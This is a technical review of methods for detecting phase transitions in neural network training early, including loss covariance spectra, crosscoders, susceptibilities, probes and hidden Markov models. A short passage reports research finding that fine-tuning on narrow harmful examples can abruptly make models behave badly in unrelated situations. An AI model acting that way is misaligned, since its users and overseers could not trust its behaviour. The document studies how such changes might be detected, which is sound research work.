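A group of loss curves can be recognised only after its losses have dropped. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) look for an earlier sign in the small fluctuations in every loss during training. They assume that a new capability affects many examples at once, since a change that helped only one example would be memorisation. Before the capability works, training must already have begun to move the parameters along a direction that affects all those examples. The losses on those examples should therefore start to rise and fall together while the average loss is still flat.

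### A covariance matrix of losses

To look for such movement, a researcher records the loss on every example in the probe set at regular intervals and keeps a sliding window of the latest $W$ readings. For examples $i$ and $j$, the covariance over the window is

$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}\big(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\big),$$

where $\ell_i(t)$ is the loss on example $i$ at reading $t$ and $\bar\ell_i$ is its average over the window. The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to be above their averages at the same time. Hennick and Corlouer call the full matrix the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a matrix that quantum chemists use to describe pairs of electrons.

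Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of joint movement, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the losses along that pattern. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues. The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, is roughly the number of patterns that account for most of the movement. Both are given below for four examples whose losses each have a variance of 1.

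| Correlation between losses | Eigenvalues | Heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 between two of the examples | 1.8, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.32 | 3.03 |
| 0.8 between every pair | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.37 |

Hennick and Corlouer use a rise in heat capacity as the warning of a transition and the participation ratio to describe it. If the heat capacity spikes first, they infer that one direction dominates and others become active later. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions become active together before one dominates.

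The two measures are closely related, however. With $n$ examples and a total variance of $T=\sum\lambda$,

$$\text{heat capacity}=\frac{T^2}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}}-\frac1n\Big).$$

At constant total variance, one can rise only if the other falls, so any difference in their timing must come from changes in the total, which is worth plotting too. The total also affects the warning itself. If every loss fluctuates twice as far, each eigenvalue becomes four times as large and the heat capacity 16 times as large, even though the correlations haven't changed. A higher learning rate could cause this, and dividing the matrix by its total variance would remove the effect.

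A short window also creates apparent correlations. With 1,000 independent losses of unit variance and 100 independent readings, random-matrix theory gives a heat capacity of about 10 instead of 0 and a participation ratio of about 91 instead of 1,000. An alarm would have to compare the heat capacity with this background level.

The method takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the probe set during training. It also uses only past readings, so it could trigger an alarm during a run. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) computes a similar covariance but takes more compute. It samples parameter settings around a single checkpoint, much as researchers do to estimate the LLC, and measures how the losses vary together across the samples. Hennick and Corlouer also have a version for the first few steps of training, which samples from a narrow distribution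 around the current parameters.

### When the landscape flattens

The theoretical case for a warning is strongest when the loss landscape flattens before a transition. Suppose the network is near a stable point, and let $w$ be its displacement along a direction in which the loss has curvature $k$. Gradient descent pulls $w$ back towards zero at a rate proportional to $k$, while the random choice of training batches keeps pushing it away. If the pushes have a constant strength $D$, then in suitable units

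$$\text{Var}(w)=\frac{D}{k},\qquad \text{relaxation time}=\frac1k.$$

When the curvature has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the variance of $w$ is four times as large, and $w$ takes four times as long to return after a disturbance. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and climate scientists and ecologists use it to look for signs of approaching tipping points.

If the loss on example $i$ has slope $g_i$ along this direction, the fluctuations add $g_i g_j D/k$ to the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$. The matrix of these contributions has only one non-zero eigenvalue, $(D/k)\sum_i g_i^2$. As $k$ falls, this eigenvalue grows relative to the other eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the heat capacity rises, eventually in proportion to $1/k^2$.

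The average training loss gives no such warning. At a stable point the slopes of the individual examples' losses cancel, so a small movement that lowers some losses raises others. The fluctuations raise the average slightly, by $\tfrac12 k\,\text{Var}(w) = D/2$, which doesn't depend on the curvature.

Hennick and Corlouer's formal results rely partly on majorization, a way of ranking lists of numbers by how unequal they are. If the total variance is fixed, moving some of it from a smaller eigenvalue to a larger one always raises the heat capacity. They claim a theoretical guarantee for the heat capacity as a precursor, but not for the participation ratio.

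The guarantee in the one-direction version above requires the landscape to change slowly enough for the fluctuations to settle, and the window to be longer than the relaxation time. Otherwise $w$ only drifts within the window, and its measured variance stops depending on the curvature. Both conditions become harder to meet as the transition approaches, because the relaxation time grows. The guarantee also requires some examples in the probe set to have non-zero slopes along the flattening direction.

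Researchers studying other kinds of networks can design their studies to meet the first condition. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022) uses the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, computed from 250 samples at each value of a control parameter. The simulations in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (2025) likewise sample each node at equilibrium before the control parameter changes again. In neural network training, the weights keep changing and may never settle.

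### Noise that weakens on flat ground

The assumption of constant noise is more doubtful. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, tracked the weights of a small digit classifier late in training, when the loss was changing slowly. They applied principal component analysis to the weights, then measured how flat the loss was along each principal component. The weights varied less in flatter directions, which is the opposite of what the formula $D/k$ predicts.

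Feng and Tu found that the variance along a direction was roughly proportional to $F^{-4}$, where $F$ is the width of the low-loss region along that direction. A direction twice as wide therefore had about one sixteenth of the variance, whereas with constant noise it would have had four times the variance. They explain this by differences between batches. Each batch has its own slightly different loss landscape, and these landscapes exert weaker pushes in flat directions, so $D$ falls along with $k$.

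*Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes a common assumption that lies between these cases, which is that the noise is proportional to the curvature. Under this assumption, the two cancel in $D/k$ and the weights vary about equally in every direction, except where the curvature is very high. Flattening would then not increase the variance. The paper notes that Feng and Tu also found longer correlation times in steeper directions, whereas critical slowing down predicts longer ones in flatter directions.

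Feng and Tu compared different directions in the same stretch of training. An early-warning signal depends on how a single direction changes over time, so their result doesn't directly refute the use of such signals. But it means we can't assume that the standard argument from physics holds for gradient descent. Testing that argument would require following a direction known to flatten before a transition and measuring both its curvature and its noise.

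### Jumps between stable basins

A transition can happen without any flattening of the loss landscape. The network may be in one basin while another becomes preferable, and both can stay steep until the network switches. In that case, the variance and relaxation time in the first basin give no warning. The free-energy example for the LLC had the same problem, since measurements in phase A couldn't show when phase B would take over.

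Hennick and Corlouer accept that early detection is impossible for a jump of this kind. They argue that it may be possible when the network must first find a narrow valley and then follow its floor downhill. The valley takes up little of the parameter space, so finding it may take a long time. Once the network begins to turn toward the valley, losses that depend on this direction should start to fluctuate together, before the network has moved far enough to improve much. They compare this to nucleation, in which a small piece of a new phase forms inside the old one and then spreads. A detector could spot this early stage, although by then the transition has already begun inside the network.

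Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, work out what covariance should do during a true switch. They consider a Bayesian learner that has probability $p$ of being in the new basin. If switching basins changes the expected losses on examples $i$ and $j$ by $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$, the switch adds

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

to their covariance, on top of the average covariance within the two basins. This term is largest at $p=0.5$, halfway through the switch. If both losses drop by 2 nats, it is 0.04 when $p$ is 1% and reaches 1 at the midpoint. In the earlier free-energy example, $p$ rises from 1% to 50% in about 500 samples, after some 54,000 samples in which it was lower. A covariance alarm would therefore give very little notice.

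A sliding window lengthens this delay. If the losses jump instantly, $p$ in the formula becomes the fraction of the window that lies after the jump. The covariance is zero until the jump and peaks when half the window lies after it, so with a window of 1,000 steps, the peak comes 500 steps after the jump.

### Four known transitions

Hennick and Corlouer tested the heat capacity on deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, and report that it worked as an early signal in all four settings without tuning. Other studies of the same transitions help clarify what each test can establish.

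**Deep linear networks** have several layers but no non-linear operations, so mathematicians can often solve their training exactly. When they start from very small weights, they show *silent alignment*, a term *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) introduced for learning that happens before the loss appreciably falls. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyses this effect in a network with many patterns to learn. The network first aligns with the patterns that link inputs to outputs in the data, while its outputs stay near zero and the loss stays at its initial value. It then learns the patterns one after another, starting with the strongest.

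The delay depends on the scale of the starting weights, $\rho$. A pattern of strength $x$ begins to contribute at a time of about

$$t=\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{2x}.$$

For $\rho=10^{-8}$ and a strength of 1, this is about 9.2. The alignment happens on a timescale of about 1, whatever the value of $\rho$. At the step size of 0.001 in Martin and colleagues' simulations, these times correspond to roughly 9,200 and 1,000 steps. The network's directions are therefore set long before the loss changes much, and Hennick and Corlouer report observing correlated losses before the amplification.

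During the alignment phase, however, the network's outputs are of order $\rho$, so with the values above such fluctuations would change the losses by only around one part in a hundred million. Smaller starting weights would lengthen the warning but make it harder to detect. The flat start is also a saddle, a point from which some directions lead downhill. Leaving a saddle is easier to anticipate than jumping between two stable basins, so success here would be weak evidence of success in the harder case.

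Lee and colleagues measured the covariance between examples in a two-layer linear network that learned facts about plants and animals. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. The covariance peaked as each distinction began to form. Removing the "dog" example for 100 epochs had the greatest effect on the loss for "cat" at around epoch 6,000, as the covariance had indicated. The covariance therefore showed when one example affected the loss on another, but it peaked at the transitions rather than before them.

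In grokking, losses on the training examples are close to zero once the network has memorised them, so they have little room to fluctuate. Losses on unseen examples are larger, but computing them requires held-out questions with correct answers, which ties the probe set to a known task. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) built a task-agnostic spectral signal that at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to respond largely to the interventions Howe had used to change when grokking happened. The heat capacity is a different signal, but it could fail in the same way if an intervention changes how much the losses fluctuate.

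**Induction heads.** Lee and colleagues ran an independent test with a closely related measure. They trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they used ordinary text to sample nearby parameters and recorded the losses on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The correlation between different sequences' losses rose sharply and then levelled off in the repeated halves, but stayed low in the unrepeated halves.

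The induction score of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the correlation did. In that run, someone who knew the mechanism would have had an earlier sign from the induction score than from the correlation. The correlation may still have risen before the behaviour improved, but Lee and colleagues did not compare the timing of the two.

Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result in another experiment, with a 3-million-parameter transformer. The losses on repeated tokens became more correlated gradually over the first 2,000 steps and then more quickly, and induction heads formed at around step 7,000. They then retrained the model several times, each time giving induction tokens four times their normal weight for 500 steps. Doing this at step 4,000 or 5,000 sped up induction, with heads forming as early as step 5,000, but doing it in the first 500 steps or at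 step 1,000 delayed induction or prevented stable heads from forming.

The correlation therefore contained information about when the network was ready to learn induction, well before the heads had fully formed. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that examples become easier to learn some time before their losses drop. But Lee and colleagues measured the correlation on text built to require induction. A broad probe set would contain many other sources of correlated loss, which might make the same change much harder to see.

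**Emergent misalignment.** Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises evidence that this change can be abrupt. Turner and colleagues found that models learned directions for misalignment within a short span of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that the behaviour changed well after the gradient norm (the size of the gradient used to update the model) peaked.

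This makes emergent misalignment a good place to look for a precursor, but it also raises the standard for a new one, because the gradient norm is available in any training run and needs no probe set. To be useful as an alarm here, the heat capacity would have to give earlier warning or fewer false alarms than the gradient norm. Even if it gave neither, its eigenvectors could still help identify what was changing.

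### Finding the examples that move together

The covariance matrix also indicates which examples are involved, which the gradient norm can't do because it is a single number. In the row of the table where two examples have a correlation of 0.8, the leading eigenvector is $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$. The two large entries mark the examples that move together. If one of them were negative, the loss on that example would tend to rise when the loss on the other fell.

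A researcher can therefore list the examples with the largest entries in the eigenvector and look for what they have in common. Lee and colleagues' formula supports this approach for an abrupt switch, because the switch adds the most covariance for examples whose losses differ most between the two basins. Clustering whole loss curves gives a similar list, but only after the losses have changed, whereas an eigenvector could in principle give one earlier.

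Adam and colleagues tested whether covariance groups examples by task. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97 until it got everything right, then computed the covariance for 10,000 inputs. The inputs formed separate clusters for addition and division, plus a small cluster of divisions with zero as the numerator. Covariances between the two tasks were close to zero. Adam and colleagues had given each task its own input vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms, which makes the separation less surprising.

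They also followed the covariance through training in an image classifier. The covariance had no coherent structure at the start, then separated animals from objects, and later picked out narrower groups such as dogs. So the grouping develops as the network learns, but they didn't test whether a group appeared before the classifier could recognise its members.

Several transitions at once would make the list harder to interpret. If two unrelated groups of examples have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of their patterns is also an eigenvector, so the leading eigenvector may combine both groups. Examples with unusually large fluctuations in loss can also dominate it. Using correlations instead of covariances would reduce that problem but give more weight to examples whose losses hardly move.

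### What the known dates leave untested

The main objection to Hennick and Corlouer's evidence is that they knew about all four transitions beforehand. They could look for a spike near a known event and choose examples on which the event would be visible. Howe points out that they report no lead time at a fixed false-alarm rate, no calibrated uncertainty and no comparison with baselines. Without runs in which no transition occurs, we can't know how often the heat capacity would spike for some other reason.

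Gradual learning can make losses move together even when no transition is coming. If two losses each fall steadily by 0.6 nats over a window, without any fluctuations, each has a variance of 0.03 and their correlation is exactly 1. A large group of examples that improves smoothly can therefore produce a dominant eigenvalue. The heat capacity could likewise rise during a transition simply because the losses have begun to fall. Subtracting each loss's trend before computing the covariance would help separate these cases from the correlated fluctuations that the theory describes.

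Hennick and Corlouer wrote before Howe's criticism, but they acknowledge that they tested known transitions. They also concede that the result depends on the choice of probe set. They present the tests as a check that the signal behaves as their theory predicts. That is a reasonable defence of the tests as a first step, but it leaves open whether someone who didn't know the date of the transition would have recognised the spike as a warning.

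## Internal features that form before behaviour changes

The covariance between losses can point to examples that may be about to change, but someone still has to guess what those examples have in common. Studying the network's internal structure could reveal more about what the network is learning. Researchers can use two methods, crosscoders and susceptibilities, to look for new structure without a list of skills. Two other studies test whether internal changes come before changes in behaviour, but the researchers in both chose in advance what to look for.

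### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Researchers often describe a representation as a sum of features, which are directions that each stand for one thing, such as plural nouns. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, because only a few are active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that finds features without labels by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each representation from a few of them.

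Fitting a separate dictionary to each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature through training. As *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains, each dictionary numbers its features independently, and dictionaries that start from different random seeds learn partly different features.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid this problem with a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on many checkpoints at once. Let $a^\theta(x)$ be the representation of token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$. The crosscoder combines all the checkpoints to compute one set of feature activations,

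$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's representation using directions specific to that checkpoint:

$$\hat a^\theta(x)=W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b^\theta_{\text{dec}}.$$

A feature therefore keeps its number and responds to the same tokens throughout, but its direction and length can change.

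The length of a feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly the feature is present there. Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns, and the network doesn't distinguish them until step 1,000. A long vector at an earlier checkpoint would make the reconstruction worse and increase the penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by its norm. Fitting the crosscoder therefore shrinks that vector to nearly zero.

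Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and norm. The norm therefore tracks how easily a probe can read the feature, but this test doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

### What formed in Pythia

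Ge and colleagues applied the method to a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, and their largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

Some features already existed in the untrained network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Other features began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times, some abruptly and some gradually. Most features also changed direction around step 1,000, and their new vectors were nearly perpendicular to their old ones.

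By then the loss had already fallen a long way. The models had first learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and their loss had approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. Most of the new features formed after this improvement, so they could not have been used to forecast it.

Among the later features in the larger model, those that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features, which respond to the second A in a repeated A B … A B, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. The more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

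The induction features seem to appear too late to mark the start of the ability. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so step 10,000 corresponds to roughly 20 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in other models by 5 billion tokens.

One possible explanation comes from the smaller Pythia model, where three features responded to long repeated passages and contributed to induction. Each was active during a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one feature for this concept, and larger dictionaries divided the concept among more features. Ge and colleagues say such splitting is rare and mainly affects features that are active often. But where it happens, an alarm for new features would go off each time one version replaced another, even though the model already represented the concept.

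### Linking features to a task

To connect features with behaviour, Ge and colleagues choose a score $m$ for a task. For subject-verb agreement, it could be the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is". They then estimate how much feature $i$ contributes to the score:

$$\text{attr}_i(x)=f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i(x)}.$$

If the feature has an activation of 2 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the feature contributes 0.6 to the score. In practice, the gradient is averaged over ten points to make this linear estimate more accurate.

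For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that marked the end of the phrase between subject and verb came later, and different features dominated at different checkpoints. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted performance on all the tasks, while removing random features had far less effect. Keeping only the top features restored performance on most tasks, but not when the model had to work out which of two named people was receiving something.

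These experiments show that the features contribute to task performance, but not that they form before performance improves. To test that, researchers would have to compare the training step at which each feature forms with the step at which the task score rises, including for features that never contribute to the task. The attribution also still depends on naming a skill, because calculating $\partial m/\partial f_i$ requires choosing a task to score.

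### Fitting a crosscoder during training

The published crosscoders work retrospectively. Their encoder adds up information from every checkpoint, so a feature's activation on a token depends partly on the end of training. Someone monitoring a run could instead fit a crosscoder to the checkpoints saved so far and refit it after each new one.

The compute needed to fit a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Refitting from scratch at each of 32 checkpoints would mean processing $1+2+\dots+32=528$ checkpoints' worth of data, 16.5 times as much as a single fit at the end. Using fewer checkpoints would reduce this, and Ge and colleagues saw nearly the same trends with 16, though with coarser timing. Each new fit could also number its features differently, so features would have to be matched across fits, which is the problem crosscoders are meant to solve. Ge and colleagues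 suggest developing versions that process checkpoints as they arrive.

Another way to reduce the work is to compare only two or three checkpoints at a time. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this and finds that features which first detect particular tokens come to detect more abstract groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. The features kept changing in this way after accuracy had levelled off, so new or changing features don't always mean that a model is about to get better at the task.

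### How components respond to a change in the data

The susceptibility of a network component, such as an attention head, is proportional to how much its weight-refined LLC would change if the training data shifted slightly. The shift makes one continuation a little more common, such as a particular word after a particular sentence.

Nobody has to change the data or retrain the network to measure this. Baker, Wang and colleagues, in *Structural Inference* (2025), estimate it from small random changes to the weights. In simplified form, the susceptibility of component $C$ to token $y$ in context $x$ is

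$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\text{Cov}\big[L(w)-L(w^*),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $w$ is a nearby setting that differs in the weights of $C$, $L$ is the average loss and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token.

For example, suppose three random changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats, and raise the loss on one token by an additional 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 nats. The covariance is about 0.033, so the susceptibility is −0.033. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, because damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than on most. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict, perhaps by favouring a different continuation.

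In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed these values for the 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages with the LLC. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers, one per head. They plotted the lists for 260,000 tokens with UMAP, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together.

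The plots showed the known induction transition, with tokens that completed a repeated pattern moving to one side between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Their average susceptibility began to change slowly around step 2,000, well before the stage in which induction heads formed. But an existing measure of how the heads connect began to rise around step 2,000 too, and calculating the average requires knowing which tokens complete a repeated pattern.

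### A structure for spacing tokens

Wang and colleagues then looked for other large changes in the plots. The most obvious involved spacing tokens, such as spaces, tabs and line breaks. Early in training, these were spread along the whole cloud of points. By step 9,000, some had formed a separate cluster, which later rejoined the main cloud as a protrusion that Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin".

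Most tokens in the fin came after other spacing tokens. The number of preceding spacing tokens increased on average towards the fin's outer edge, in some cases to several hundred. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had probably developed a way to tell spacing tokens apart and count them.

UMAP can create clusters that don't exist in the original data, so the researchers drew the plots with a wide range of settings and dismissed anything that didn't appear in all of them. They also averaged the original susceptibilities, without UMAP, over tokens preceded by at least a given number of spaces. The average changed with that number, which is evidence for the pattern that doesn't depend on the plots.

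Three more models with different random seeds also developed a fin, but the way it formed varied. The early separate cluster appeared in only one of the three, so it would not reliably indicate that the fin was about to form.

The fin would also be easy to miss with a simpler summary. It was not visible in the first three principal components, which accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the susceptibilities. The information that separated these tokens therefore seems to lie in the remaining 1.6%, which would barely affect a measure like effective dimension.

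This is good evidence that a method can reveal structure nobody was looking for, but weaker evidence that it can reveal a new capability. Wang and colleagues did not identify the mechanism behind the fin or test whether the model's predictions after long runs of spaces improved when it formed. They also coloured the tokens using eight predefined patterns, including spacing, so the unexpected counting was visible through a category they had already chosen.

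Automatic clustering could reduce dependence on such lists. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable susceptibility clusters in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. About half matched features from sparse autoencoders, and the clusters remained coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

A susceptibility depends on only one checkpoint, unlike a crosscoder's features, so a researcher could compute it during training. The researcher would still have to choose suitable settings for the sampler, as with the LLC. Wang and colleagues chose their four checkpoints using the known stages and recognised the fin by looking at the plots. A forecast would need a rule for when a new group of tokens is distinct enough to trigger an alarm.

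### Features that form while the loss is flat

Researchers have not yet shown, with either crosscoders or susceptibilities, that the structures these methods find form before behaviour changes. The evidence for this order is stronger in algorithmic tasks, where researchers know which intermediate results a solution should need.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, carried out 18,544 training runs on ten tasks, including binary arithmetic and graph search. On six of the tasks, as compute increased, the lowest loss achieved barely improved over a range of budgets and then dropped rapidly. Single training runs also showed a slow phase followed by a fast one.

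Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for intermediate results from standard algorithms, whereas Billa had probed for the answers themselves. For instance, they looked for the carry at each position in binary addition, and for the queue of points still to be explored in breadth-first search, which explores a network outwards from a starting point. The probes could read some of these intermediate results, which they call quiet features, before the loss began to fall steeply. They suggest that the loss stays high because the model needs several intermediate results before it can produce correct answers.

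The weights can also keep changing during a plateau, as Barak and colleagues saw on parity. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) examines this on modular addition. Apart from weight decay, the optimiser it uses takes steps of a fixed length whenever the gradient isn't zero.

But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and Barez and colleagues urge care about what researchers conclude from the presence of information. Naidu and colleagues therefore removed quiet features to see whether performance suffered. If a probe calculates $w\cdot x+b$, they replace the representation $x$ with

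$$x^*=x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Moving the representation $x$ to the nearest point $x^*$ where $w\cdot x^*+b=0$ is the smallest change that makes the probe give both possible values a probability of one half. For example, if $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(2,1)$, then $x^*=(0.8,-0.6)$, and $w\cdot x^*=0$. The table shows how much more accuracy fell after this change than after removing a random direction.

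| Task and input size | Feature removed | Extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | 6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 20.3 |
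| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.05 |
| Largest-sum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 43.6 |

Most of the features mattered, but two could be removed with almost no effect, even though a probe could read them. Naidu and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that every addition model had a loss below $10^{-9}$ before ablation, so these models had already solved the task. Removing the carry therefore shows that a finished model uses it, but it does not show that the carry found during the flat phase caused the later improvement.

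The gap matters because many quiet features became harder to read with probes after the transition. Naidu and colleagues say this may mean that the model had switched to a different representation. A more direct test would be to suppress a feature during the flat phase and see whether this delays the drop in loss. Truong and colleagues ran a similar test on grokking by preventing the usual collapse in spectral entropy.

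The preprint reports that the features don't always form in the order the algorithm would need them, and that some pairs appeared together even though one depended on the other. The features therefore also don't provide a simple way to tell how close the transition is.

Researchers could train these probes during a run, using only the current checkpoint. But like Billa's probes, they need labels, in this case the correct values of features chosen from a known algorithm. A crosscoder's main advantage is that it doesn't need labels. A useful experiment would be to fit one to checkpoints from the flat phase alone and check whether it finds the carry, because early features are known to exist in this task.

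### Steering a model before ordinary prompts work

A model may already have an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models to draw large red, large blue and small red circles, each from a prompt that specified colour and size. The training data included no small blue circles, so drawing one required combining colour and size in a new way.

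Park and colleagues tried to get small blue circles from each checkpoint using the ordinary prompt, an exaggerated prompt that asked for a stronger blue, and a direct intervention that added or subtracted components for particular concepts inside the network. The exaggerated prompt and the intervention worked consistently in all five runs from about step 6,000. With the ordinary prompt, some runs succeeded at around step 8,000 and others failed.

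Moving the part of the network that processes prompts from a successful final checkpoint into earlier ones also made ordinary prompts work from roughly step 6,000. This suggests that after that point the models were learning to connect the prompt to an ability they already had. The transplant requires the final checkpoint, so it couldn't serve as a warning, but the exaggerated prompt and the intervention could both be tried during training.

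The gap could be much longer with real photographs. Park and colleagues trained a model on pictures of celebrities and asked for a combination of gender and hat that it had not seen. Interventions began to work at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million.

Whether successful steering counts as a forecast depends on how one defines the capability. If it means responding correctly to ordinary prompts, steering gave about 2,000 steps of warning in the runs that later succeeded and a false alarm in those that did not. If it also includes responding correctly to exaggerated prompts, the transition had already happened by step 6,000. That change was sudden and none of the methods worked before then, so steering gave no warning of it.

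Park and colleagues also defined the concepts in advance. They trained classifiers to recognise colour and size in the generated images, and they needed to know which concept to strengthen. Their experiments show that standard tests can miss a known ability, but they don't provide a way to find an unknown one.

### Deciding which new features matter

If researchers don't name a skill in advance, they have to work out afterwards which new features matter. Ge and colleagues tested six tasks and variants, and each depended strongly on a few dozen features at most. Even if each had used a different set of 100 features, the total would be 600, or 0.6% of the largest dictionary. If an alarm went off for every new feature, mostly features with no known connection to any of these tasks would therefore trigger it.

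The other features may support abilities that Ge and colleagues did not test. None of these studies counts the new features that support no capability, and an exact count would require a complete list of capabilities. Researchers could instead remove each feature and measure the change in loss on a broad probe set, which would identify the features that affect predictions on those inputs.

Interpreting the features is another obstacle. Ge and colleagues used a language model to summarise what activates a feature, which allows labelling far more features than people could read through. But even an accurate label may not show what a feature will be used for. For example, the label "responds to the preceding token" would suggest copying only to a reader who already knew how induction works.

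## Fifty-three measures compared on overlapping transitions

Most of the studies so far tested one or two signals on their own networks, each with its own rule for dating a transition, so we can't tell from their results whether, for example, effective dimension is a better signal than the LLC. A fair comparison would require computing many measures on the same training runs and dividing every curve into phases by the same procedure. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can divide the curves without anyone naming a skill. It is a statistical model that sorts a sequence of measurements into a small number of states.

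### Dividing a run into states

An HMM assumes that the network is in one of a few states at every checkpoint. Researchers can't observe the state, only measurements that depend on it, such as the size of the weights. Each state depends only on the one before it, with a fixed probability $a_{jk}$ of moving from state $j$ to state $k$. In a Gaussian HMM, the measurements $z_t$ in each state follow a normal distribution:

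$$p(s_t=k\mid s_{t-1}=j)=a_{jk},\qquad z_t\mid (s_t=k)\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

If the probability of leaving a state is 0.01 per checkpoint, the network stays there for 100 checkpoints on average, so one odd reading rarely changes the inferred state. Suppose a measure averages 0 in state A and 2 in state B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the network never goes back from B to A. The network has been in A, and the next five readings are all 1.5. Each reading is about 2.7 times as likely in B as in A, but a switch at any one checkpoint is improbable, so the probability of B is still below 3% after the first reading. It first exceeds one half after the fifth, when it reaches 71%. In the most probable sequence of states given all five readings, the switch occurs at the first of them.

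Nobody knows the averages or the transition probabilities beforehand, so the Baum–Welch algorithm estimates them from the data. It starts with a guess, works out how probable each state is at each checkpoint, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats.

### Training maps from 40 random seeds

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used HMMs to study why training runs that differ only in their random seed learn at different speeds. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, none of which refers to a skill. They then fitted a single HMM to many runs. To choose the number of states, they set aside a fifth of the runs and used a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. They call their diagram of the resulting states and transitions a training map.

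They trained 40 networks in each of their main settings. On the modular addition task from Nanda and colleagues, the map had several routes from the initial state to the one in which the networks generalised. The fastest runs went there directly, while slower ones passed through one or two extra states. On the direct route, the size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. On the slower routes, it first fell by either 0.59 or 2.08, so both smaller and larger drops were associated with later generalisation.

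Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, all went through the same states in the same order. When Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilise training, runs left the initial state by one of two paths. Runs on one path needed 3,530 steps on average to reach the target accuracy, and runs on the other needed 7,260. Conversely, with a stabilising component and smaller batches, networks learning modular addition no longer split between paths and learned the task about 30 times faster.

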